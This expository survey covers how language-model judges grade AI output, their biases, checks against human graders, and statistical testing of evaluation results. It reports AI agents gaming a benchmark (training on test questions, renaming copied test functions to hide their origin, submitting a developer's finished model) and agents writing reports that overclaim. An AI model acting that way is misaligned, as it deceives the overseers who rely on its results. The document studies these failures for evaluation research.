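| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Verbosity bias evidently persists, since Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's study despite having one of the lowest correlations in Norman and colleagues'. Formatting had a larger effect than padding on most of Soumik's judges. People may also find formatted text easier to read, but on 30 of the pairs, two people preferred it only 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges preferred it 73–97% of the time. A developer could therefore improve its model's grades by training it to use more headings.

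### Self-preference bias

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, but the study had too little data to determine whether this was bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a language model judge gives its own medical answer with the rank outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names gives little protection.

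*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for much of the evidence that models favour their own answers. A model that gets a question wrong is likely to be unsure when it judges answers to that question, and may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore compared how often a judge picked its own wrong answer with how often it picked another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the difference as self-preference. On one set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B had favoured its own worse answer 39.1% of the time, but only 6.8 percentage points remained after this correction. About half of the earlier results that the researchers re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

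Some self-preference survives such checks. Pombal and colleagues looked at programs that had failed a test and counted how often each judge wrongly said they had passed. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to make this mistake about its own programs than about those of unrelated models. The ratio exaggerates the practical effect, because GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall. It was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups when the researchers sorted programs by how hard they were to judge. (In the easiest group, GPT-5 made no such mistakes about its own work.)

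On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other models did, after adjustment for its general leniency. That difference could change the ranking of two models with close scores. But GPT-5 may have been right in some of these disagreements, since the panel's verdicts are not a medical standard. The Llama models showed no strong self-preference on the same benchmark.

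Judges may also favour answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models, with no judge grading its own answers. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the other three. The usual method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others. It would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were better. The study instead compared different judges' support for the same answers and found a bias of 7.6 points for both.

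Better methods have thus reduced the estimates of self-preference, but there is no good evidence that the bias itself has shrunk since 2023.

### Swapping the order

The standard remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and to record a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result counts as a tie.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders, and recording a tie when the verdicts differ, stops a judge from awarding a win on position alone, but it also discards useful verdicts. Soumik found that this method raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on ordinary MT-Bench comparisons. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks attractive, it lowered accuracy for all five judges, by up to 11 points for GPT-4o. Accuracy fell because the judge had often been right in one order, and a tie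 counted as an error.

Swapping the order of the answers works particularly badly when the judge is very unstable. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs, so more than half the comparisons became ties. Randomising the order takes less computation and balances the bias across a large test, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

Rubrics have an order too, because the prompt has to list the criteria and possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) proposes rotating these lists so that each item appears equally often in every position, which requires several judgments per answer.

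### Reference answers and reasoning

A reference answer helps with questions that have a correct solution. In the 2023 mathematics test, asking GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut its errors from 14 out of 20 to 6. Errors fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the answers to be graded, then received its solution as a reference. When the judge writes its own reference, this only works for problems it can solve. For harder problems, someone else has to supply and check the solution.

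Open-ended answers can be graded against a list of facts that a good answer should contain. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, grading with such lists reversed people's preference between two answers 817 times, compared with 1,102 times for GPT-4.1 without a list. It also agreed with people less often when they chose a clear winner (1,862 times, compared with 2,298). The lists made the grading more cautious, which is useful if a wrong verdict is worse than a tie.

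Prompting the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict was the safest general remedy in Soumik's study. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87% and did not lower any judge's results on either benchmark. It also reduced Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias toward formatted answers, though the bias remained strong in both.

### Finer rubrics

Specific criteria make a grade easier to explain and check, but they do less to remove bias. When Soumik added five general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, agreement with people on MT-Bench changed by −1 to +2.2 points, and Llama's accuracy on LLMBar fell by 8 points. Criteria this general may have the same problem as "helpful" in the jacket example.

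Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with yes-or-no criteria than with pairwise choice, but about the same amount as with a single score. Self-preference persisted even when software could verify the criteria, such as whether a text contained a comma. On HealthBench, criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than those about accuracy.

Removing criteria that judges disagreed on also reduced the bias. An evaluator who does this should check what the remaining criteria cover, because a medical test without its communication criteria may no longer measure whether patients would understand the advice.

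### Panels and peer grading

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. Pombal and colleagues formed one with judges from five model families. It was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though still some. Including accurate judges helped more than including many families.

A panel's results depend on which models are in it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that represented model families equally. Adding more models may also help little, because models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent judges would, and all nine were wrong on roughly 5% of items.

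Loi, Muià and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBench*, extended the panel to the whole evaluation (the system is unrelated to AutoBencher and AutoBenchmark). In each round:

1. One model writes a task, and all the models rate it. The system rejects tasks with low ratings.
2. Every model answers the task.
3. Every model grades all the answers, including its own.
4. The system averages the grades, giving more weight to models whose own answers have scored well so far.

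After 40 rounds, the panel's ranking of 12 open models had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.63 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With a single judge, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.59. Twelve models are too few to show that the panel's smaller advantage, on GPQA, was more than chance.

Weighting models this way assumes that a model that answers well also grades well. The weights also have little effect when scores are close, since a model that averages 4.5 gets only 1.5 times the weight of one that averages 3. A model that overrates its own answers slightly raises its score and therefore its weight. Loi and colleagues warn that the system could become an "echo chamber" in which models reward one another's weaknesses. They compared the rankings only with other benchmarks, so detecting this would require a direct comparison with human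 grades.

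## Checking the AI's grades against human assessors

A judge model's biases vary between tasks, so evaluators need to have people grade a sample of the answers it will grade, then compare the two sets of grades. Evaluators can also use the human grades to correct the judge's overall result, which sometimes takes far fewer human grades than a fully human evaluation.

### A validation study step by step

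1. Draw a random sample of the answers that the judge will grade, with a separate sample for each system under test.
2. Have at least two qualified people grade each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Measure how often these people agree with one another, and settle their disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.
4. Compare the judge's verdicts with the settled grades.
5. Count the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails.
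6. Correct the judge's pass rate, with a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of human grades.
7. Repeat the study when the judge or the system under test changes.

Bad answers are often scarce. If 23% of a system's answers are bad, a random sample of 200 contains about 46 of them, and an estimated specificity of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that uses results from a small pilot to find the best mix of good and bad answers. For a judge with 95% sensitivity, 70% specificity and a pass rate of 80%, the best sample of 200 has about 76 bad answers. If evaluators looked for bad answers only among those the judge failed, they would miss the ones it passed and overestimate its specificity.

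The last step takes less work for a new judge than for a new system, because a new judge can grade answers that people have already labelled. A new system writes new answers, which may contain mistakes that the judge has never had to detect. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in judges trained specifically for grading.

### Correcting the pass rate

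The answers that a judge passes include good answers it recognised and bad ones it missed:

pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

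Suppose a judge passes 80% of system A's answers and 78% of system B's. Its sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.70 on A's answers and 0.90 on B's, perhaps because A's mistakes are more fluent. A's true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. B's is 0.68 / 0.85, or 80%, so B is the better system. The judge passed so many of A's bad answers that A's score was about 3 points too high. B's score was 2 points too low because the judge failed more of B's good answers than it passed bad ones.

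An evaluator who measured the judge's errors only on A and applied them to B would get 0.48 / 0.65, or 74%. This correction widens A's false lead from 2 points to 3. The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, so using one system's error rates for another distorts the comparison most when the judge is poor.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. The test used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key, so the true scores were known. Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's lead as estimated from the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

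| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (a divisor of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Only prediction-powered inference, explained below, ranked the models correctly, but it made the lead three times too large. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than searching for the method with the most attractive result.

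Lee and colleagues defend using the same judge error rates for different systems when the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. One set of human labels could then be used for many systems. But evaluators can check this condition only by labelling some answers from each system, which reduces the amount of labelling they save. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the judge's accuracy did not differ detectably between the two models, yet correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still put Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically tied.

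### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine a few human grades with many machine grades. It also works for numerical scores and for differences between systems. In its simplest form:

estimate = judge's average on all the answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge passes 80% of system A's 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, it passes 82% and people pass 79%. The judge's pass rate is 3 points too high on the sample, so we subtract 3 points from 80% and estimate that people would pass 77% of all the answers. The human grades alone would have given 79%. That is probably too high, because the judge's pass rates of 82% and 80% suggest that the sample happened to contain slightly better answers than the full set.

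A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the labelled sample. If the judge's grades are unrelated to the human grades, the weight falls to about zero and the result is close to the average of the human grades.

The labelled answers have to be a random sample of the answers being evaluated. If an evaluator deliberately chose bad answers for half the sample, the judge would look 12.5 points too generous, and the estimate for A would fall to 67.5%. Lee and colleagues point out that the sensitivity and specificity formula avoids this problem because neither quantity depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that evaluators choose what to test without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a version for rankings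 that use earlier results to decide which models to compare next.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on data from machine translation competitions. When they used a language model's scores alone, their 95% confidence intervals were narrow but contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Combining the same scores with human grades brought that rate close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human grades alone. With small samples, the standard significance test could produce too many false positives, so they recommend a permutation test, which compares the result with what random reshuffling would produce.

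### How many human grades it saves

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and machine grades. A squared correlation of 0.5 halves the number of human labels needed. In the example above, the squared correlation is 0.47 for system A and 0.67 for system B.

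Needing fewer human grades can make a comparison feasible. In the table's example, system B's true lead over system A is 3 points. The table shows roughly how many answers from each system people would have to grade for a 95% interval of typical width to exclude a tie. It assumes unlimited judge verdicts and separate samples for the two systems.

| Method | Human grades per system |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 1,370 |
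| Sensitivity and specificity correction, with equal numbers of good and bad answers | 1,140 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 590 |

With only 200 labels per system, none of the methods could reliably identify the better system. Testing both systems on the same questions would usually help, because Gao and colleagues found that using different questions made estimates less precise in nearly all their comparisons.

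The sensitivity and specificity correction can be less precise than using the human grades alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise than the same number of human grades. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the correction is more precise only when the true share of good answers is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

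Savings are also limited when the system under test is as good as the judge, which is common with the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, correction can at most halve the number of human labels. The savings they measured in practice were smaller. System B's 67% saving is possible because the judge grades 94% of B's answers correctly, while B gets only 80% right.

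Evaluators can reduce human grading further by dividing the answers into groups on which the judge's accuracy differs, then sampling from each. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports considerably narrower confidence intervals with this approach. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators still treat the judge's verdicts as correct or rely on rough fixes such as combining several prompts.

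### Comparisons with experts

A study from the research organisation RAND, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared judge models with experts on four tests: school essays, written biology questions, an agent's attempts to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. It measured error as the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. GPT-4.1's error was 13.4% on essays, 12.0% on biology, 3.8% on DNA orders and 9.8% on harmful requests. The essay error amounts to more than half a mark on the 1-to-6 scale the experts used.

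The judges did best with a simple prompt containing the experts' own rubric. When a language model rewrote the rubric for the harmful requests in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%.

The researchers also had non-experts grade the essays and the biology answers. The non-experts' errors were 15.9% and 18.7%, both higher than GPT-4.1's, and GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much. However, only three people graded each test, so one careless grader could have changed the result. After adjustment for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was 3 points on the essays and a statistically insignificant 1.5 points on biology. This is reasonable evidence for replacing untrained graders with an AI judge, but not for replacing the experts, whose scores served as the correct answers. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer ones may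 do better.

In an earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by 4 points in both fields, which is equivalent to only one of the 25 questions.

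The reasons the experts and GPT-4 gave for their choices are more informative than these percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and focused on whether the answer had followed the instructions. It also treated longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much detail would overwhelm a patient.

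GPT-4 is now old, but *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, found the familiar biases in the one leading model it used as a judge. It concludes that human evaluation is still the best way to assess open-ended work.

### When a model may take an assessor's place

A fair test compares the model with a person in the same role. Evaluators can set aside each human assessor in turn and measure how well that person and the model each agree with the rest of the group. If the model agrees with the group at least as well as the people do, it is a candidate to replace one of them. By this standard, GPT-4 was not ready to replace a dietitian or a psychologist in 2024.

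Average agreement can still hide errors that favour one system. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* offers a way to look for them. It summarises a longer paper, *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The method fits a statistical model to all the grades, from people and judges together. In simplified form:

score = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the system + effect of that grader on that system

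The last term, the combined effect of grader and system, detects favouritism. In the earlier example, the judge was 3 points too generous to A and 2 points too harsh on B. Its average error was half a point, so a check of its overall leniency would find almost nothing, but this term would show the 5-point swing that reversed the ranking. Evaluators can add terms for answer length or individual questions, and the model gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The worked examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but are not evidence that any particular judge is reliable.

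The framework also lets evaluators decide in advance how large a difference between human and machine grades would matter. If the whole range of plausible values for the difference falls below that limit, they can treat the two graders as equivalent. *Skewed Score* mentions a commonly used limit of about 0.18 on the log-odds scale. A difference that large could raise a pass rate from 80% to almost 83%, a bigger change than the gap between A's and B's raw scores. Evaluators should therefore base the limit on the decision they have to make.

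### Chehbouni and colleagues' four challenges

Chehbouni and colleagues question whether people should rely on judge models yet. They challenge the assumptions that these models can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, make evaluation scalable, and are cost-effective.

SummEval, a collection of summaries graded by people, is a common test for judge models. Its assessors rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries at once. Of three later studies that compared judge models with those ratings, only one used the original definition of fluency. Another supplied its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3, and the third gave no definition. If the assessors and the judge model had different instructions, it is unclear what their agreement measures.

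The same argument can be made against human assessors. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study disagreed on a quarter of comparisons. *EuroExec* acknowledges that a different group of experts would have produced different numbers, and that adding new models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. Human grading is also slow and expensive, and people have their own biases. With a judge model, other researchers can at least repeat the grading, as long as its developer keeps the same version available.

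This reply justifies comparing judge models with real assessors rather than perfect ones, but it doesn't make a validation study with poor labels reliable. The corrections described above estimate the grade people would have given. If the assessors and the judge model both miss the same fluently written mistakes, the corrected result will also be wrong, and its confidence interval won't account for the error. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule, and Gao and colleagues leave disagreement between assessors out of their calculations.

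Disagreement among human assessors can also be informative. Two experts who disagree about a drug dose should look for the error, but two people who disagree about whether a joke is hateful may both have good reasons. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that judge models, which tend to agree with one another more than people do, can hide these differences of opinion. When a question allows more than one reasonable answer, evaluators should report how opinion was divided and compare the judge with that division, not with a single majority label.

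Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges apply their own interpretation of the criteria instead of the one they were given, and that they confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. They also cite an experiment in which small changes to harmful text made safety judges classify up to 100% of it as harmless. A validation study can measure ordinary mistakes, but it offers little protection against a system that has learned to exploit the judge, because the labelled sample may contain no attempts to do so.

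One objection to the scalability of AI judges is that developers use them in training as well as in testing. A system trained on one model's output may then get high marks from a related judge for reasons unrelated to quality. Human grades of the new system's answers can reveal this, but grades collected for an older system may not.

They accept that judge models are usually cheaper than people, but they are concerned about effects that don't appear in the evaluator's budget, such as energy use and lost income for the online workers who used to do the grading. They also mention a benefit missing from the budget, which is that a machine can spare people from reading or watching traumatic material. They do not reject judge models. Results from expert fields support their caution for specialised work, but the evidence against using judge models in place of untrained graders is weaker.

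### Whether reviewers catch the judge's mistakes

Many organisations try to keep people in control by having them review the AI judge's verdicts. This is less work than grading from scratch, but it exposes reviewers to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information should raise doubts. Psychologists first studied it in pilots who used automated cockpit aids.

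Judge models may encourage automation bias because their explanations can be convincing. Chehbouni and colleagues note that these explanations often sound plausible even when they are wrong, and that the studies they reviewed did not check whether an explanation reflected the real basis for the verdict. A reviewer who reads a confident explanation first may look only for evidence that supports it.

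In one method from RAND's experiment, a language model split the experts' rubric into smaller criteria, software set their weights, and a human reviewer approved the result without changes. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 23.5% with these criteria and 9.8% with the original rubric. The approval was not evidence that the grading would be accurate, but the reviewer may not have been biased, since it is hard to tell from a list of criteria how accurately a model will apply them.

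Having people review only some of the verdicts can also make the pass rate less accurate. Suppose system A produces 1,000 answers, of which 769 are good. The judge wrongly passes 69 bad answers and wrongly fails 38 good ones, for a pass rate of 80%. If people review only the failures, perhaps because the developer appeals against them, and correct all 38 mistakes, the pass rate rises to 84%. The true rate is 77%, so the corrections more than double the error. Reviewers also need to see a random sample of the passes.

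The safest approach is to have people grade answers before they see the AI judge's verdicts, as in a validation study. If that takes too long for every answer, evaluators can do it for a random sample and let people review the rest with the verdicts visible. Evaluators can also test how attentive the reviewers are by planting some wrong verdicts. If reviewers overturn only 12 of 20 planted mistakes, they are probably missing many of the judge's real ones too.

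## Comparing systems, reporting results and proposing improvements

Evaluators who trust the grades still have to decide whether one system is really better than another, what they can claim and what to change next. AI agents now do this work too, but they often fail to account for noise.

### Telling a real difference from noise

Suppose system A solves 82% of 500 questions and system B solves 79%. If each had answered its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or 2.5 percentage points. A's 3-point lead would be 1.2 standard errors, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 23% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which requires a difference of about 1.96 standard errors.

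But A and B answered the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question.

| | B solved it | B failed it |
|---|---|---|
| A solved it | 375 | 35 |
| A failed it | 20 | 70 |

The 445 questions on which both systems succeeded or both failed don't show which is better. If the systems were equally good, each of the other 55 would be as likely to favour A as B. A alone succeeded on 35 of these and B alone on 20. The difference of 15 has a standard error of √55, or about 7.4, so A's lead is about 2.0 standard errors. This paired comparison, known as McNemar's test, is more sensitive than an unpaired one because the two systems tend to fail the same hard questions. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 157 questions, and A's lead would again have been about 1.2 standard errors (15 / √157).

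A lead of 2.0 standard errors is borderline. An exact calculation with 55 coin tosses puts the probability of a lead at least this large arising by chance at about 6%, compared with 4% from the approximation. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 points. Even if the true lead is 3 points, a repeat with 500 new questions would reach significance only about half the time. It would be equally wrong for an agent to call A's lead proven after the first test or to write "there is no difference" after a repeat that missed significance.

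### Searching through metrics

The 5% threshold applies to a single comparison planned in advance. If an agent compares two equally good systems on 20 independent metrics, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one difference looks significant, and a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) that at least one such difference favours the agent's new version. Even 12 independent metrics, the average for one assistant in the EvalAgent study, would give a 46% chance of at least one false difference.

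Real metrics usually overlap, which lowers the risk. But an agent can also vary the prompt, the subset of questions or the scoring rule, and each variation is another chance to find a difference that is only noise. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 metrics, each would need a difference of about 3.0 standard errors, so A's lead would not be significant. This correction only works if someone knows how many comparisons the agent made, and it is better to count them from the transcript than from the report.

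In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this kind of selection in two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which take a study from hypothesis to finished paper. They invented a task about sequences of symbols so that the systems could not have seen it before. They found no sign that the systems deliberately reported the most flattering metric, although the order of the metrics in the instructions affected which ones the systems chose. But both systems biased their reports by using test-set scores to choose which experiments to include, favouring those with good test scores even when the training or validation results were weak.

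### One benchmark or all the questions like it

A significant result also leaves open which questions it applies to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained.

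Suppose a system solves the same 80 of 100 questions every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and more runs add nothing. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of about 4 points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. More generally:

variance of the average score = variance between questions / number of questions + variance within questions / (number of questions × runs per question)

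Only the second term matters for benchmark accuracy, while both matter for generalized accuracy. If A and B would each repeat their own answers on every run, A is certainly 3 points better on those 500 questions, but its lead could differ on other questions like them, which are usually what a buyer cares about. The calculation assumes that the benchmark is like a random sample of those other questions, which is doubtful when its creators picked questions for being hard.

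Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of every system and the difficulty of every question together. In simplified form:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

The statistical model treats the difficulties as random draws from the wider class of questions. On results from 22 language models, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, often with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

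The model also helps explain the scores. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%: word problems about small tables, and questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from one question to the next. Adding questions would therefore do more to make the table score precise, while repeating runs would help more with the logic score. In the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the labels that the question writers had assigned. An agent that describes a model's performance on "expert-level" questions may therefore be relying on a label that is a poor guide to their difficulty.

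### Reports that claim more than the data support

An agent can calculate every number correctly and still write a misleading report. In *Agentic IT*, a test for the analyst firm AIMultiple, Kalelioğlu (2026) had 12 models each design, run and report on two benchmarks. All 24 scoring scripts reproduced their reported numbers. When Kalelioğlu damaged five stored responses in each attempt, every script's results changed, so none of the results were hard-coded. But 15 of the 24 reports made claims that went beyond their results.

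That count is less reliable than the check on the numbers, because it presumably came from the study's panel of judge models. The two main judges disagreed on 200 of 700 criteria, and a third judge usually agreed with the more lenient one, so a stricter panel might have failed more reports. But one unsupported claim was enough to fail a report, so the count doesn't show how misleading the reports were. None of the 24 attempts had tested its scorer with blank answers or known correct ones, so the reports had little evidence that their scores measured anything.

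Academic work supports the same conclusion. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 papers that nine agents had written about open research problems. Only 21 had passed an integrity check by a judge model. The researchers then had people trace 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

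A simple search for the reported number would therefore miss most of these errors, since in their data it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. Their checker also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. People agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only 23% of all the claims. Most of the rest were traceable too, so a failed check is a reason for a person to review the claim. The integrity verdicts also depended on the judge, since a second judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

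In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on real requests from users of their company's scientific assistant. Overclaiming was the most common failure, appearing in 31.4% of assessments. Judge models made these assessments too, so the exact rate is uncertain.

The better evidence on faulty conclusions comes from human experts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents completed the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had run experiments too small to detect an effect and presented the negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly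 added caveats and carried on. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading.

Reviewers need more than the report to catch these problems. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit papers from the AI scientist systems for four kinds of methodological fault. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Many developers don't release enough for this kind of audit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of 24 systems came with code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

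In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) check agent-written projects by reading the code, to see whether it does what the report describes, and by rerunning the experiments. Rerunning alone is not enough, because a script that prints a stored number will reproduce it perfectly. They had to leave out 92 of the 188 projects they considered, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable.

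### Measuring, changing and measuring again

Many evaluation reports end with recommendations, and an agent can carry them out itself. It measures a system, changes it, measures it again and keeps the change if the score goes up.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small base model's performance on one of seven benchmarks. A base model can continue text but has had little training in following instructions. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 first tested the base model on 20 programming problems, and the model solved none. The first round of training ran out of time, so Claude trained it again on less data. The new version solved 28.7% of 150 problems. After another round with more data, it solved 37.3%. Using Claude cost $4.62.

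The first improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The second is only 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two measurements as separate samples, though a paired comparison might give a clearer result.

The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across the benchmarks, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained further. Much of the gain probably came from teaching the models to format their answers, since the base models scored 18.1% when the prompt included examples. Agents did better on narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own general-purpose version scored 67%.

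An agent that repeatedly revises a system and reports the best test score will tend to overstate the system's performance, even without cheating. Suppose it makes 20 versions, none better than the original, and each has an 80% chance of solving any of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.8 points, and the best of 20 scores will average about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. The agent will therefore report about 83% on average, but the version it chose will average 80% on new questions. Some changes also fit peculiarities of the test data, as Grok's question weights did in *EvalResearchBench*.

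An agent can also raise the score by cheating. Rank and colleagues told agents not to train on test questions, but a judge model flagged 23 cases across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Some agents loaded the test questions directly as training data. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a script and, in one case, added a suffix to the function names, which disguised their origin. It also looked up which test items its model had failed and wrote training examples to correct those failures. Kimi K2.5 abandoned training and submitted the developer's finished model. The researchers gave flagged runs the base model's score.

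### Choosing the next experiment

A loop of automated experiments can waste most of its computing time on poor ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they program. The tested model describes an experiment in words, and a fixed agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the results. The tested model then interprets the results and designs the next experiment. This continues until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

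The eight tasks involve work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. They used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. If that attempt took 40 GPU hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model is twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The interval is wide mainly because efficiency varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but dropping that task for every model barely changed its result. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have risen more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

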